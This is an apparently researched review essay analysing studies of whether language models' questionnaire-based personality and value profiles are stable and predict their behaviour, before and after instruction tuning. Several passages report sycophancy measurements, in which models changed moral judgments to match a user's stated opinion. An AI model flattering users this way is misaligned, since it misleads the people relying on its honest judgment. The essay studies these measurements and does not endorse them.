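In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) measured variation more directly. They tested 18 models, including six matched pairs, on the Big Five and on self-regulation, the ability to manage one's thoughts, emotions and behaviour in pursuit of a goal. Each model answered each statement three times for every combination of three prompts and three temperatures, or 27 times in total.

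After tuning, the answers varied significantly less on five of the six traits. The reductions in the 2025 text are 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, but a figure caption gives 60% to 66%, so the size of the drop seems less certain than its direction.

The meaning of these percentages also depends on whether the variance is calculated within each model or pooled across all of them. Pooled variance is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their averages. Suppose six base models have average scores of 2, 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5 and 4, and each gives the same answers every time. After tuning, their averages are 3.8, 3.9, 4, 4, 4.1 and 4.2, and each model still gives the same answers every time. The pooled variance falls 96%, from 0.42 to 0.02, because the models' averages have moved closer together, although no model has become more consistent.

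This worry is realistic because tuned models tend to converge on similar profiles. After tuning, the models in the study generally scored higher on openness, agreeableness and self-regulation, and lower on neuroticism. However, the researchers also plotted each model separately and describe a reduction in variability there too. At least part of the reduction therefore probably occurs within models, but a pooled figure would overstate that part.

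Scores near the end of a scale also have less room to vary. On a five-point scale, ratings that average 3 can have a variance of up to 4, if half are 1 and half are 5. Ratings that average 4.5 can have a variance of at most 1.75. So if a model moves towards the most desirable answers, its ratings could vary less just because they are closer to the end of the scale.

The test also covered only a narrow range of contexts. The three prompts were an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". None changed the topic or gave the model a character to play. Much of the variation among the 27 answers probably came from random sampling, and the study would need a baseline of repeated runs with the same prompt to separate this from the effect of the prompts. The results suggest that tuned models repeat their answers more reliably, but they are weak evidence that the models'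 profiles stay stable when the context changes.

### Self-reports and behaviour

Han and colleagues then tested whether the questionnaire answers predicted what tuned models did in other tasks. In a card game, they asked the model how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over and told it that a bad card would end the game. A word-sorting task measured stereotypes. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model for a yes-or-no judgment on a moral dilemma, then asked again after telling it that the user would choose the opposite. Two other measures compared the model's stated confidence with its accuracy and with the confidence it stated when asked again.

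Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists would expect from people, about what chance would give. For example, agreeable people are more likely to go along with others. Among larger models, those with higher agreeableness scores were also more sycophantic, but among smaller models the relationship was significant in the opposite direction.

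Personas widened the gap between models' questionnaire answers and the behaviour those answers were supposed to predict. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, the models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but their sycophancy hardly changed.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Much of the same group revisited the question a year later in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the first study's measures may have been too broad. Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Questions about a person's intentions in a specific situation predict actions much better, with a correlation of about 0.47.

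The researchers therefore wrote questions about the tasks themselves. For example, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. They tested 11 recent models on four tasks, both with the questions and the task in the same conversation and with them in separate conversations.

The table shows the correlation between self-reports and behaviour in each set-up. The last two columns show the correlation between the two set-ups, first for self-reports and then for behaviour. The self-reports are the model's stated intentions, except for honesty, where the researchers used its attitude.

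| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Steadiness of self-reports | Steadiness of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding implicit bias. The Big Five predicted almost nothing. Three of its 88 correlations were significant, fewer than the roughly four that chance would produce, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

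Some of the 0.40 correlation may come from the questions influencing the behaviour. A model's stated intention is still in its context when it starts the task, and the researchers found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. Asking the questions in a separate conversation removes this influence, and only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, then kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

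The sycophancy results are the most relevant to stability. The models' stated intentions were fairly similar in the two set-ups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Based on the questionnaire alone, these models would have seemed reasonably stable.

Behaviour on the implicit bias task was almost perfectly steady, but models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias sorted words in a *more* stereotyped way. Kocielnik and colleagues say this fits their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show a similar reversal. That reading is generous, since they also cite typical correlations of 0.15 to 0.25 in people, in the opposite direction. Either way, the models' self-reports were a misleading guide to their behaviour on this task.

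Personas again improved the models' answers more than their behaviour. They made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but did not restore a positive link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it.

Schwartz's portraits deliberately leave out the setting, so a value profile is closer to the Big Five than to these task-specific questions. It would probably also predict particular choices poorly, which fits the weak correlations Kovač and colleagues found between their characters' values and donations. Neither of the two studies that measured behaviour did so in base models, so it is unclear whether tuning brings answers and behaviour closer together or only makes the answers more stable.

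## The 2026 study that compared ratings, choices and free answers

Users mostly ask a model for advice or a decision, not for ratings of portraits. In *STONIC*, published in August 2026, Chetvergov and colleagues tested whether models express the same priorities when the form of the answer changes. They gave each model the same situations as ratings, forced choices and open questions. They varied the task, not an earlier conversation.

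The 5,144 situations came from four existing collections.

| Collection | Situations | Ready-made responses to each | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePortrait | 104 | 5 | Longer social situations |
| AIRiskDilemmas | 3,000 | 2 | AI policy and deployment |
| DailyDilemmas | 1,360 | 2 | Everyday personal and practical decisions |
| MoralChoice | 680 | 2 | Short moral choices |

The researchers tested 35 configurations, each a model with a fixed prompt format and settings. Twenty used tuned models and 15 used base models, and they included 13 matched pairs. Each configuration received 27,944 requests, including the PVQ-40. The researchers weighted the four collections equally in the averages so that AIRiskDilemmas did not dominate.

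### One situation in three formats

In one ValuePortrait situation, about advice on a divorce, the tuned model GLM-4.7-Flash first rated each of the five responses without seeing the others. It rated how similar each response was to its own thoughts, using the six answer options from the PVQ-40. Response 3, which recommended personal growth and a support network, got the highest rating, 4.5 out of 6.

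The model then chose between the responses two at a time, and saw each pair in both orders. Response 1 won all eight of its comparisons, including the two against response 3. When the model wrote its own answer, it recommended getting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources to regain control.

Across all the situations, Stimulation and Benevolence ranked highest in the model's ratings, Self-Direction and Benevolence in its choices, and Security and Achievement in its free answers. The profile from choices is based on only the 53% of forced choices that were usable.

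The three prompts also contain slightly different questions: what resembles the model's thoughts, what it would "do or endorse", and what should be done and why. A person could reasonably feel closest to one response and still choose another, so some of the disagreement may come from the differences between the questions.

### Ratings usually predicted choices

To compare ratings with choices, the researchers gave a model 1 point for choosing the response it had rated higher, 0 for choosing the other and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. A model that chose at random would average 0.5.

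Seventeen configurations had enough usable answers for an estimate, and all 17 scored above 0.5 in every collection. Ten of them, all tuned, met every condition the researchers had set in advance, and their median score was 0.73. Qwen3.6 27B had the highest score, 0.86.

Because of ties, two models that behave quite differently can both score 0.73. One might have no ties and choose the higher-rated response 73% of the time. The other might rate both responses equally in 54% of pairs and always choose the higher-rated one in the rest.

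The other seven configurations also passed the statistical test, and their effects went in the same direction in all four collections. They failed only the remaining condition, that at least 80% of the answers in each collection, from at least 80 situations, be usable. The split between ten and seven therefore reflects how well the models followed the answer format. It is not evidence that ratings failed to predict choices in the seven, or that those models were inconsistent.

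The researchers also had each model choose between its own free answer and the ready-made responses. They scored a comparison +1 if the model preferred its own answer in both orders, −1 if it preferred the other response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. This preference may not reflect stable values. A model might prefer its own answer because it includes reasons, which the prompt asked for, while the MoralChoice alternatives are actions without reasons. It might also favour its own style of writing.

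### The order of the options

Changing the order of two responses significantly affected the choices of all 18 configurations with enough data. Ten favoured option A and eight favoured option B. Ministral 8B chose A 66% of the time and the tuned Llama 3 8B chose it 39%, although each response appeared equally often in both positions.

The researchers report a median effect of only 2 percentage points, but biases in opposite directions partly cancel in that figure. If direction is ignored, the median is about 7 points. An effect of that size would leave most clear preferences unchanged, but it could decide a close choice. A study that used only one order could not separate a weak preference from an effect of the order.

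### Turning answers into value profiles

To calculate a profile, a program first scores each text on how far it supports or opposes each of Schwartz's ten values. The profile from ratings gives more weight to the scores of responses that the model rated highly. The profile from choices adds the scores of the chosen response and subtracts those of the rejected one, and the profile from free answers uses the scores of the model's own text.

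| Profiles compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| PVQ-40 and free answers | 0.04 |

Individual models varied widely. The correlation between ratings and choices ranged from −0.38 to 0.95.

Ratings and choices are based on the same ready-made texts, so if the scorer misreads one, the mistake affects both profiles. Free answers are new texts, and the scorer makes different mistakes on them. Part of the fall from 0.73 to 0.43 could therefore come from the scorer rather than the model.

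The researchers tried five scoring methods and found large disagreements between them. Their main method uses one model to pick out statements about values and another, ValueLlama, to judge whether each statement supports or opposes a value. When they replaced ValueLlama with a classifier called DeBERTa, the two profiles of the same free answers had a median correlation of 0.39. This change altered a profile about as much as switching from ratings to free answers did. A third scorer, FULCRA, agreed better with the main method, with a correlation of 0.71. Some disagreement is legitimate, because DeBERTa detects whether a text mentions a value, while ValueLlama also judges whether the text supports or opposes it, so a text that criticises power should get different scores from them.

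Three people also labelled the values in 200 free answers. The researchers then calculated how often each scorer ranked a text containing a value above one without it, where guessing would give 0.50. The result was 0.89 for FULCRA (on the 91 texts it had scored), 0.78 for the method with DeBERTa and 0.59 for the main method. The main method found no values in 47% of free answers, so no configuration had enough scored text to meet the researchers' conditions, and they treat the profile correlations as exploratory.

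### Questionnaire profiles and generated text

The lowest correlation, 0.04, is between the PVQ-40 and free answers. The next table shows where each value ranked on average. Its columns cover 14, 18, 23 and 34 configurations because not every model had usable answers in every format.

| Value | PVQ-40 | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
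| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Conformity ranks near the bottom in the questionnaire and near the top everywhere else. This could be a real difference, since a model may reject obedience in general and still recommend following the rules in a particular dilemma. The top value in the free answers also depended on the subject matter, with Security first in AIRiskDilemmas and MoralChoice and Benevolence first in ValuePortrait.

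The fall of Universalism from second to ninth is less convincing. With DeBERTa in place of ValueLlama, Universalism came first in the free answers. The average rankings in the first and last columns correlate at 0.15, and moving Universalism alone from ninth to first would raise this to 0.48. This correlation is therefore weak evidence that questionnaires and free answers produce unrelated rankings.

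In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaires with generated text without using a scoring program. They used the ValuePortrait situations and responses, which 681 people had rated for similarity to their own thinking. Those people had also filled in the PVQ-21, a shorter version of the portrait questionnaire. A response counted as expressing Benevolence if people who scored high on Benevolence tended to identify with it.

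The researchers then calculated the probability of the model giving each response to the situation. A model's score for a value was the average log-probability of the responses tagged with that value. In eight tuned models, the rankings from the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 correlated at 0.74 on average. The rankings from response probabilities correlated with those from the two questionnaires at only 0.31 and 0.28.

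This method gives higher scores to values whose responses happen to be short, because the probability of a whole response falls with every additional word. When the researchers used the average per token instead, the correlations with the questionnaires fell to −0.04 and −0.16. The gap between the two kinds of profile remained, but the generation profile evidently depends on how one handles length.

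Song and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's scores depends on which value an item measures. For the PVQ-40 it was 53%, compared with 23% for random labels. For generation probabilities it was about 4%, the same as for random labels. The researchers take this as evidence that models may lack the stable dispositions the questionnaires suggest. Another possibility is that the probabilities mostly reflect wording and style, which would hide any values a model has. When the researchers replaced the probabilities with people's similarity ratings of the same responses, the values explained more of the variation than random labels did, so the responses carry some information about values. But people were judging whether they agreed with a response, not how likely they were to write it word for word.

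The researchers think the questionnaire results are tidy because the portraits make it obvious what they measure. Seven of the models could usually tell which value a portrait was about, but did little better than chance with the ValuePortrait responses. So a model could recognise a portrait of a kind person and give the socially desirable rating.

Personas also affected the two kinds of profile differently. When the researchers told models to answer as people aged 80 or over, PVQ-40 scores shifted much as they do among real people of that age, with a similarity of 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity for generation probabilities was 0.05. Averaged over eight such personas, the similarity was 0.60 for PVQ-40 scores and −0.03 for generation probabilities.

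### Unusable answers from base models

Chetvergov and colleagues used formats that were much harder for base models than for tuned ones. A rating counted only if the model returned one of the six phrases and nothing else, so a base model that wrote "like me" and then kept writing would presumably fail. The share of usable ratings was zero for 13 of the 15 base models, 0.5% for another and 33% for Granite 3.3.

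Base models varied more on forced choices. The four Qwen base models almost always gave usable choices, though they gave almost no usable ratings. Seven other base models gave no usable choices. Nearly all base models could write free answers. Some tuned models also failed. For example, Phi-3 Medium gave no usable ratings or choices.

Instruction tuning raised the share of usable answers in all 13 pairs, by a median of 35 percentage points. But no pair had enough usable answers from the base model to compare how well ratings predicted choices before and after tuning.

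Dropping the unusable answers and comparing the rest could still mislead, because the usable answers may come mostly from easy or mostly from hard situations. Suppose a base model's choices match its ratings in 90% of 40 clear-cut situations and 55% of 60 harder ones, or 69% overall. Its tuned version gives usable answers in all 100 situations and matches in 75%. If the base model gives usable answers only in the clear-cut situations, it will score 90% and look more consistent than the tuned model. If it gives them only in the harder ones, it will score 55%, well below its overall 69%. Counting unusable answers as inconsistent would also mislead, because it would treat a formatting failure as evidence about the model's values.

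Granite 3.3 was the only base model among the 17 with an estimate. Its score of 0.58 was the lowest, compared with 0.73 for its tuned version. The difference may not be an effect of tuning, because the base model's score comes from the minority of situations it could answer. A fairer comparison would use only the situations that both versions answered, though even these might not be typical.

### What the matched pairs can show

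The researchers found no statistically significant difference between base and tuned models in any of five comparisons after correcting for the number of tests (the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.078). Two of the comparisons, including the main one about ratings and choices, had no pairs to test, so the result doesn't show whether tuning has a large effect on this kind of consistency or none.

The p-value of 0.078 is not very informative, because one of the measures that received it, the share of usable answers, rose in all 13 pairs. The test could not produce a lower value, so no effect, however large, could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The test compares the median difference with the medians that result from randomly flipping the signs of the differences. When all 13 differences are positive, a random median is as high as the real one only if the seven largest differences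 all stay positive. The chance of this is 1 in 128, or 1 in 64 counting both directions, and multiplying by five to correct for the five tests gives 0.078. A simple sign test on the same 13 pairs gives about 0.001 after the same correction.

Four pairs did have enough forced choices for other comparisons. The last two columns give the order effect and the match. A positive order effect means a preference for option A. The match is how much more the values in a model's choice and free answer agree when both concern the same situation than when they concern different ones.

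| Pair | Preference for own answer, base → tuned | Order effect, base → tuned | Match of choices and free answers, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.060 → 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.72 → 0.82 | −0.11 → −0.02 | 0.058 → 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 0.57 → 0.77 | −0.07 → −0.08 | 0.067 → 0.070 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.59 → 0.81 | −0.14 → 0.11 | 0.050 → 0.052 |

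The tuned models answered more consistently, but the values in their choices matched those in their free answers only about as well as before tuning. This evidence is only suggestive, because three of the model pairs come from one developer and the base Granite model again gave many unusable answers.

### Forcing an answer

Taking the most probable answer letter, as Kovač and colleagues did, produces an answer from every model, but that answer may not reflect the model's values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took the most probable option number on opinion survey questions from three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. All three models chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the researchers excluded these answers because they could not be interpreted as value preferences.

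One of the three was Qwen3-8B-Base, which Chetvergov and colleagues also tested. In their forced choices, it picked option A about 44% of the time, a fairly mild bias. The prompt can evidently affect whether a base model seems able to express a preference.

The same difficulty arises outside research on values. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter base model, asked to score texts against written criteria, gave only scores of 0 or 10. Its tuned version gave the same score to 67% to 95% of the texts, depending on the task. The paper concludes that, at this size, comparing base and tuned models cannot separate what tuning taught the model about the subject from its ability to act as a judge.

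Song and colleagues reduced these problems in a comparison of four matched pairs of base and tuned models. They used the probabilities of the numbered answers, averaged them over both orders of the options, and gave all the models the same prompts without a chat template. They also rewrote the portraits to make the values less obvious. For example, they changed someone who wants to be rich to someone who wants their bank balance to grow every year.

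The table shows how much of the variation in PVQ-40 ratings depended on the value a portrait measured.

| Pair | Original portraits, base → tuned | Rewritten portraits, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 64% | 48% → 37% |
| Gemma3-4B | 19% → 52% | 46% → 55% |
| Gemma3-27B | 49% → 75% | 46% → 45% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% → 54% | 42% → 43% |
| Mean | 42% → 61% | 45% → 45% |

Tuning made the ratings more orderly in every pair on the original portraits, but the average gain disappeared on the rewritten ones. This suggests that tuned models respond more strongly to a value when they can easily recognise it, which could make their questionnaire profiles look more coherent than their values are. The evidence comes from only four pairs, and the p-value of 0.0625 is again the lowest the test could give. Like Cronbach's alpha, the measure doesn't show whether a profile stays stable across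 contexts.

Tuning also did not consistently bring the models' questionnaire answers closer to what they would write. The average correlation between PVQ-40 profiles and generation profiles was 0.32 in the base models and 0.34 in the tuned ones. The correlation rose in two base-tuned pairs and fell in the other two.

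## Two 2026 studies of profiles under situational pressure and in value conflicts

Two studies from September 2026 changed the situation described in the prompt, whereas Chetvergov and colleagues changed the form of the model's answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues questioned 106 models in 625 situations for *Do LLMs Have Values?*. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave ten current tuned models dilemmas in which two values conflict. The first study includes many matched pairs of base and tuned models, and the second includes one.

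### Each model as a cloud of profiles

Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked every model 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in each of 625 situations, or about 150,000 queries per model. Each situation combined economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy, with five possible levels for each factor (5⁴ = 625).

The survey was not designed around Schwartz's values, so five language models voted on which of the ten values each question reflects. Some of their decisions look odd. For example, all five linked a question about the importance of friends to Stimulation and Conformity, though Benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to oneself, seems a more natural choice. Such decisions have little effect on findings about whether a profile changed, but they make findings about which value changed less certain.

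Each situation gives one profile of ten scores between 0 and 1, and together a model's profiles form a cloud. The centre of the cloud is the average profile, and the spread is how far the profiles lie from it. For example, a model that scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on Security in three situations has the same centre as one that scores 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61, but a much larger spread.

A small spread means that the situation hardly affects the answers, so the spread directly measures stability across contexts. But it can give a different result from ipsative stability, which depends only on the order of the values, not the gaps between them. The published formula also doesn't centre the scores, so a situation that makes a model agree more with everything would increase the spread without changing the model's priorities.

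The spread in the paper's main table is harder to interpret than this definition suggests. The researchers used a program called UMAP to flatten the ten dimensions into a two-dimensional map, then measured the size of an ellipse fitted to each model's cloud. UMAP is designed to keep similar profiles close together, but it can stretch or shrink distances, so an ellipse twice as large doesn't necessarily mean that the scores varied twice as much.

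The researchers also compared the models' clouds with those of national groups of survey respondents, using the original ten dimensions. The squared distance between two clouds combines the gap between their centres with differences in their size and shape. The gap between centres accounted for about 92% of this distance between models and people. Eleven of the 21 models had less total variance than any national group.

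The researchers conclude that these models are more ordered than any human population, but they compare one model's answers across situations with the answers of many different people. One person who answered the survey in 625 imagined situations would probably also vary less than a whole country does. The result is consistent with a model behaving like a single respondent, but it doesn't show that the model is unusually stable compared with one person.

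### What tuning did to the spread and the centre

Zhang, Chen and colleagues mapped the base and tuned versions of Bloom-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. In all three pairs, the tuned model's cloud of points was more compact than the base model's and had a different centre.

The narrowing is more interesting because the scoring method could have hidden it. The study weights each answer option by the probability the model gives it, so a hesitant base model would tend to get middling scores in every situation, and therefore a narrow cloud. Hesitancy may have made base models look consistent in a similar way in the study by Moore and colleagues. Here, the base models still had wider clouds. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers show the narrowing only on the flattened maps and give no spread figures for the pairs.

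They do give figures for the centres of 18 Qwen pairs and six Llama pairs. The table shows how far some of these centres were from the human centre on the map.

| Pair | Distance, base | Distance, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| Llama2-13B | 1.62 | 1.78 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.70 | 7.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.07 | 4.45 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.41 | 10.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.36 | 0.85 |

According to the main text, the direction of the shift depends on the model family. It reports that tuning moved Qwen models almost directly towards the human centre, while early Llama models moved in another direction and newer ones deviated less. The appendix only partly supports this and suggests that the direction also varies within families. After tuning, nine of the 18 Qwen models were closer to the human centre and nine were farther away. Among the Llama models, two moved closer and four moved away.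 The appendix also describes the largest changes of angle in Llama 3.2, the newest Llama generation in the study, contrary to the trend in the main text.

The researchers measure the shift as the difference between the two distances, which can be much smaller than the distance the centre moved. If a base model's centre is one unit to the left of the human centre and the tuned model's is one unit to the right, the centre has moved two units but the difference is zero. The small difference for Llama2-13B, 0.16, is therefore only a lower limit on how far its centre moved.

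According to the study, greater capability and more thorough tuning make a model's values "crystallize" into a tight, stable core. The main table doesn't fit this account well. Closed models, such as the GPT and Claude families, are supposedly more crystallized, but their average spread is given as 0.159, compared with 0.110 for open models. The 12 closed models listed actually average 0.186. The published 0.159 matches the average without Claude Opus 4.6, which has the largest spread in the table, at 0.480. The medians, which outliers hardly affect, are also higher for closed models (0.138) than for open ones (0.081).

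The researchers acknowledge that the open models have a lower average spread, but argue that these models' centres are scattered, and take this as a sign of incomplete crystallization. Scattered centres show how much the models differ from one another, not how steady each one is. The evidence that open models differ more from one another is also mixed. Nine of the 12 closed models resemble the same type of human respondent, while the open models are divided among three types. But six of those nine are GPT models, and the closed models' distances from the human centre cover a wider range (0.54 to 1.51) than the open models' (0.41 to 1.15).

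These results don't contradict the narrowing in the three matched pairs. Closed and open models differ in size, developer and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tuning.

### How the profile responds to rising pressure

The cloud shows how much a profile varies in total. To find out which situations cause the variation, Zhang, Chen and colleagues fitted a curve for each value and each of the four factors:

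size of shift ≈ χp − γp²

Here p is the level of pressure, from 0 to 1, and the shift is the distance from the model's score without a situation. The coefficient χ measures how strongly the value responds to light pressure, and γ measures how much the response levels off. For example, with χ = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, the shift is 0.15 at half pressure and 0.20 at full pressure.

Power, Stimulation and Hedonism were the easiest to shift, while Universalism and Benevolence hardly moved. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. A single stability figure for a model would therefore hide large differences between its values.

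The formula uses the size of the shift but not its direction, so random variation also counts as movement. If noise alone moved a score by the same amount at every level of pressure, the fitted curve would rise and then level off, as it would for a real response. The researchers averaged over many prompts, which should keep the noise small. Repeated answers to the same prompts would show how much remains.

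Asking models to reason step by step before answering reduced their overall sensitivity to the situation (the square root of the sum of all the squared coefficients) by about 12%, from 1.58 to 1.39. Sensitivity to economic pressure, norms and hierarchy fell by 10% to 14%, but sensitivity to risk rose by 13%. Reasoning also moved the profile itself, especially towards Hedonism and Achievement, so two studies of the same model could find different values and different stability if only one used step-by-step reasoning.

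### From the questionnaire to concrete conflicts

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues studied which value a model puts first when two conflict. They paired values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, such as Power and Universalism, and wrote three scenario templates for each of 12 pairs, 36 in all. In one, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse and must decide whether to stop and help. They used GPT-4o to write five versions of each template with different details.

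In the neutral condition, the prompt asked what the people involved should do and why. For each of the two conflicting values, GPT-4o then rated from 1 to 6 how much the answer's author resembled someone who holds that value as a core principle. On a sample of answers, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.75, about the same as the human raters' correlation with one another (0.76).

The researchers centred the ratings twice, first on the model's own average and then on the average of the ten values, and compared the resulting profile with one from the PVQ-40. Tradition rose by 0.78 and Benevolence by 0.64, both in all ten models, and Self-Direction rose by 0.65 in eight. Conformity fell by 0.99 and Power by 0.38 in nine models, and Universalism fell by 0.53 in eight. (The amounts are averages over all ten models.)

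The researchers describe this as a move from ideals to pragmatic priorities. The label fits some changes better than others, since it is unclear why Tradition would be more pragmatic than Power. The two tests also differ in ways that could produce part of the shift. For the questionnaire, the researchers told models to compare each portrait with the guidelines they were trained to follow, and gave helpfulness, safety and neutrality as examples. This could have raised or lowered the questionnaire scores for particular values.

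The conflicts also pair each value with only a few others. Power, for example, is always paired with Universalism or Benevolence, never with Tradition. If a model ranked Power above Tradition but below Benevolence, the conflicts would not reveal the first preference.

The fall of Conformity is also the opposite of what Chetvergov and colleagues found, since it ranked much higher in their dilemmas than in their questionnaire. Both studies show that a model's profile changes between a questionnaire and a dilemma, but the direction of the change seems to depend on the dilemmas, the prompt or the scorer. Neither study therefore shows a model's "real" priorities.

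### Following an assigned perspective

Next, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues told the models to answer as someone with a stake in the conflict. In a scenario about a dam that would harm countries downstream, one role was a strategist trying to maximise state power and the other was an environmentalist. If a model follows its role, a value should score highest when the role supports it, lowest when the role opposes it, and in between when there is no role.

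This order held for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. If the three scores had been ordered at random, about 17 combinations would have matched. Of the seven exceptions, four were ties and three were small reversals of at most 0.17. Four of the seven involved Universalism, which already scored so high without a role that there was little room to raise it.

The count of 93 is a poor measure of how far the models moved. Supporting and opposing roles were 2.46 points apart on average on the six-point scale, but this gap varied widely among models with perfect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro Preview both followed the expected order for all ten values, yet their average gaps, according to the published scores, were about 1.3 and 3.6 points. Even when playing someone who supported Power, GPT-5.6 Sol remained below its own average on that value.

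The researchers also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to base their whole outlook on one named value. That value then ranked first in all 20 cases, even when it was Power, which had previously ranked ninth and tenth.

These shifts are wanted changes in Kovač and colleagues' sense. The models read the role immediately before answering, so the test doesn't show whether they would keep to it in a long conversation. Kovač and colleagues found that characters' profiles became more alike in long conversations. The roles also practically name the value they support, so a model can follow one by writing what a strategist or an environmentalist would be expected to say.

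### Choices under pressure

In the pressure condition, the prompt included a warning that any delay would lead to total systemic failure. The model had to choose one value over the other and could not suggest a compromise.

Security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 on average, with increases from 0.07 in GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.29 in Qwen3-Max. Hedonism fell in all ten, by 0.47 on average. Achievement rose by 0.39 and Conformity by 0.33, while Tradition fell by 0.54 and Stimulation by 0.32. Conformity and Tradition moved part of the way back towards their places in the questionnaire.

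A message about imminent collapse makes safety more relevant, and a sensible person might also give it more weight, so the rise of Security isn't necessarily a sign of unstable values. The prompt also changed the format from open advice to a forced choice, which could alter the profile even without the urgency.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max three versions of the pressure prompt. The mildest left out the catastrophe and only discouraged compromise. The shifts it produced still correlated at 0.74 with those from the standard version, so the catastrophe probably doesn't fully explain them. But all three versions asked the model to choose between two options, so the test can't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of that format.

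Hedonism and Stimulation fell under pressure in both September studies. But Achievement fell under high pressure in the study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues and rose in the other study's value conflicts. One study used survey questions about general attitudes and the other used dilemmas, so there may be no profile under pressure that holds across tasks.

A final test asked models to discuss either the benefits of a value or its possible harms. GPT-4o rated the attitude in each answer from −2 (strong rejection) to +2 (strong support). When asked about harms, all ten models were negative about Power, Achievement, Hedonism, Stimulation, Conformity and Tradition. None were negative about Self-Direction or Universalism, which averaged +0.57 and +0.79. Even when asked about benefits, the models were slightly negative about Power and Conformity on average. A model that readily argues for Power in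 a role may therefore still assess it differently from Universalism.

### The one matched pair in the conflict study

All ten models in the main experiment were tuned. In an appendix, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B using the same prompts.

Both the base and tuned versions followed assigned perspectives, scoring highest in the supporting role and lowest in the opposing role. Tuning is therefore not necessary for this ability, at least in this model. However, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent base models may have been trained on text written by other language models. The base model here could therefore have learned some habits of tuned assistants before its own tuning.

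Under pressure, the two versions behaved very differently. The table shows the changes in relative priority that the researchers report in the text.

| Value | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

The base model's rise in Power was far larger than the average shifts in the ten tuned models, none of which exceeded 0.6 in either direction. Its tuned version shifted much less than the base model on Power, Universalism and Conformity, but more on Hedonism and Stimulation.

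Another, simpler explanation for the base model's results is that it may have favored whichever option was labelled A. The pressure prompt offered options A and B, and the scenario library always lists Power, Stimulation and Hedonism first in their pairs, and Conformity and Universalism second. If the prompts kept this order, a preference for option A would raise the first three values and lower the other two, which matches the direction of all five changes in the table.

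Such a preference would not be surprising, since Liu and colleagues found a very strong one in three smaller base models. It wouldn't explain why Power rose about ten times as much as Hedonism, but the effects of pressure and option order can't be separated until someone runs the pair with the options reversed. The tuned version's changes don't follow this pattern, and neither do those of the ten models in the main experiment, where Security rose even though it is always listed second.

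The researchers call the comparison exploratory and specific to one model family. A single pair of models isn't enough to establish how often tuning makes a profile more stable under pressure, or whether the result comes from tuning in general or from Qwen's training data.

### Narrow profiles that still move on request

The two studies measure responses to different things, so their findings can both be true. One describes tuned models as having a tight core of values, and the other shows them changing priorities whenever the prompt assigns a role. A model can give similar answers across situations when it isn't asked to change its priorities, and very different answers when a user explicitly asks for another point of view.

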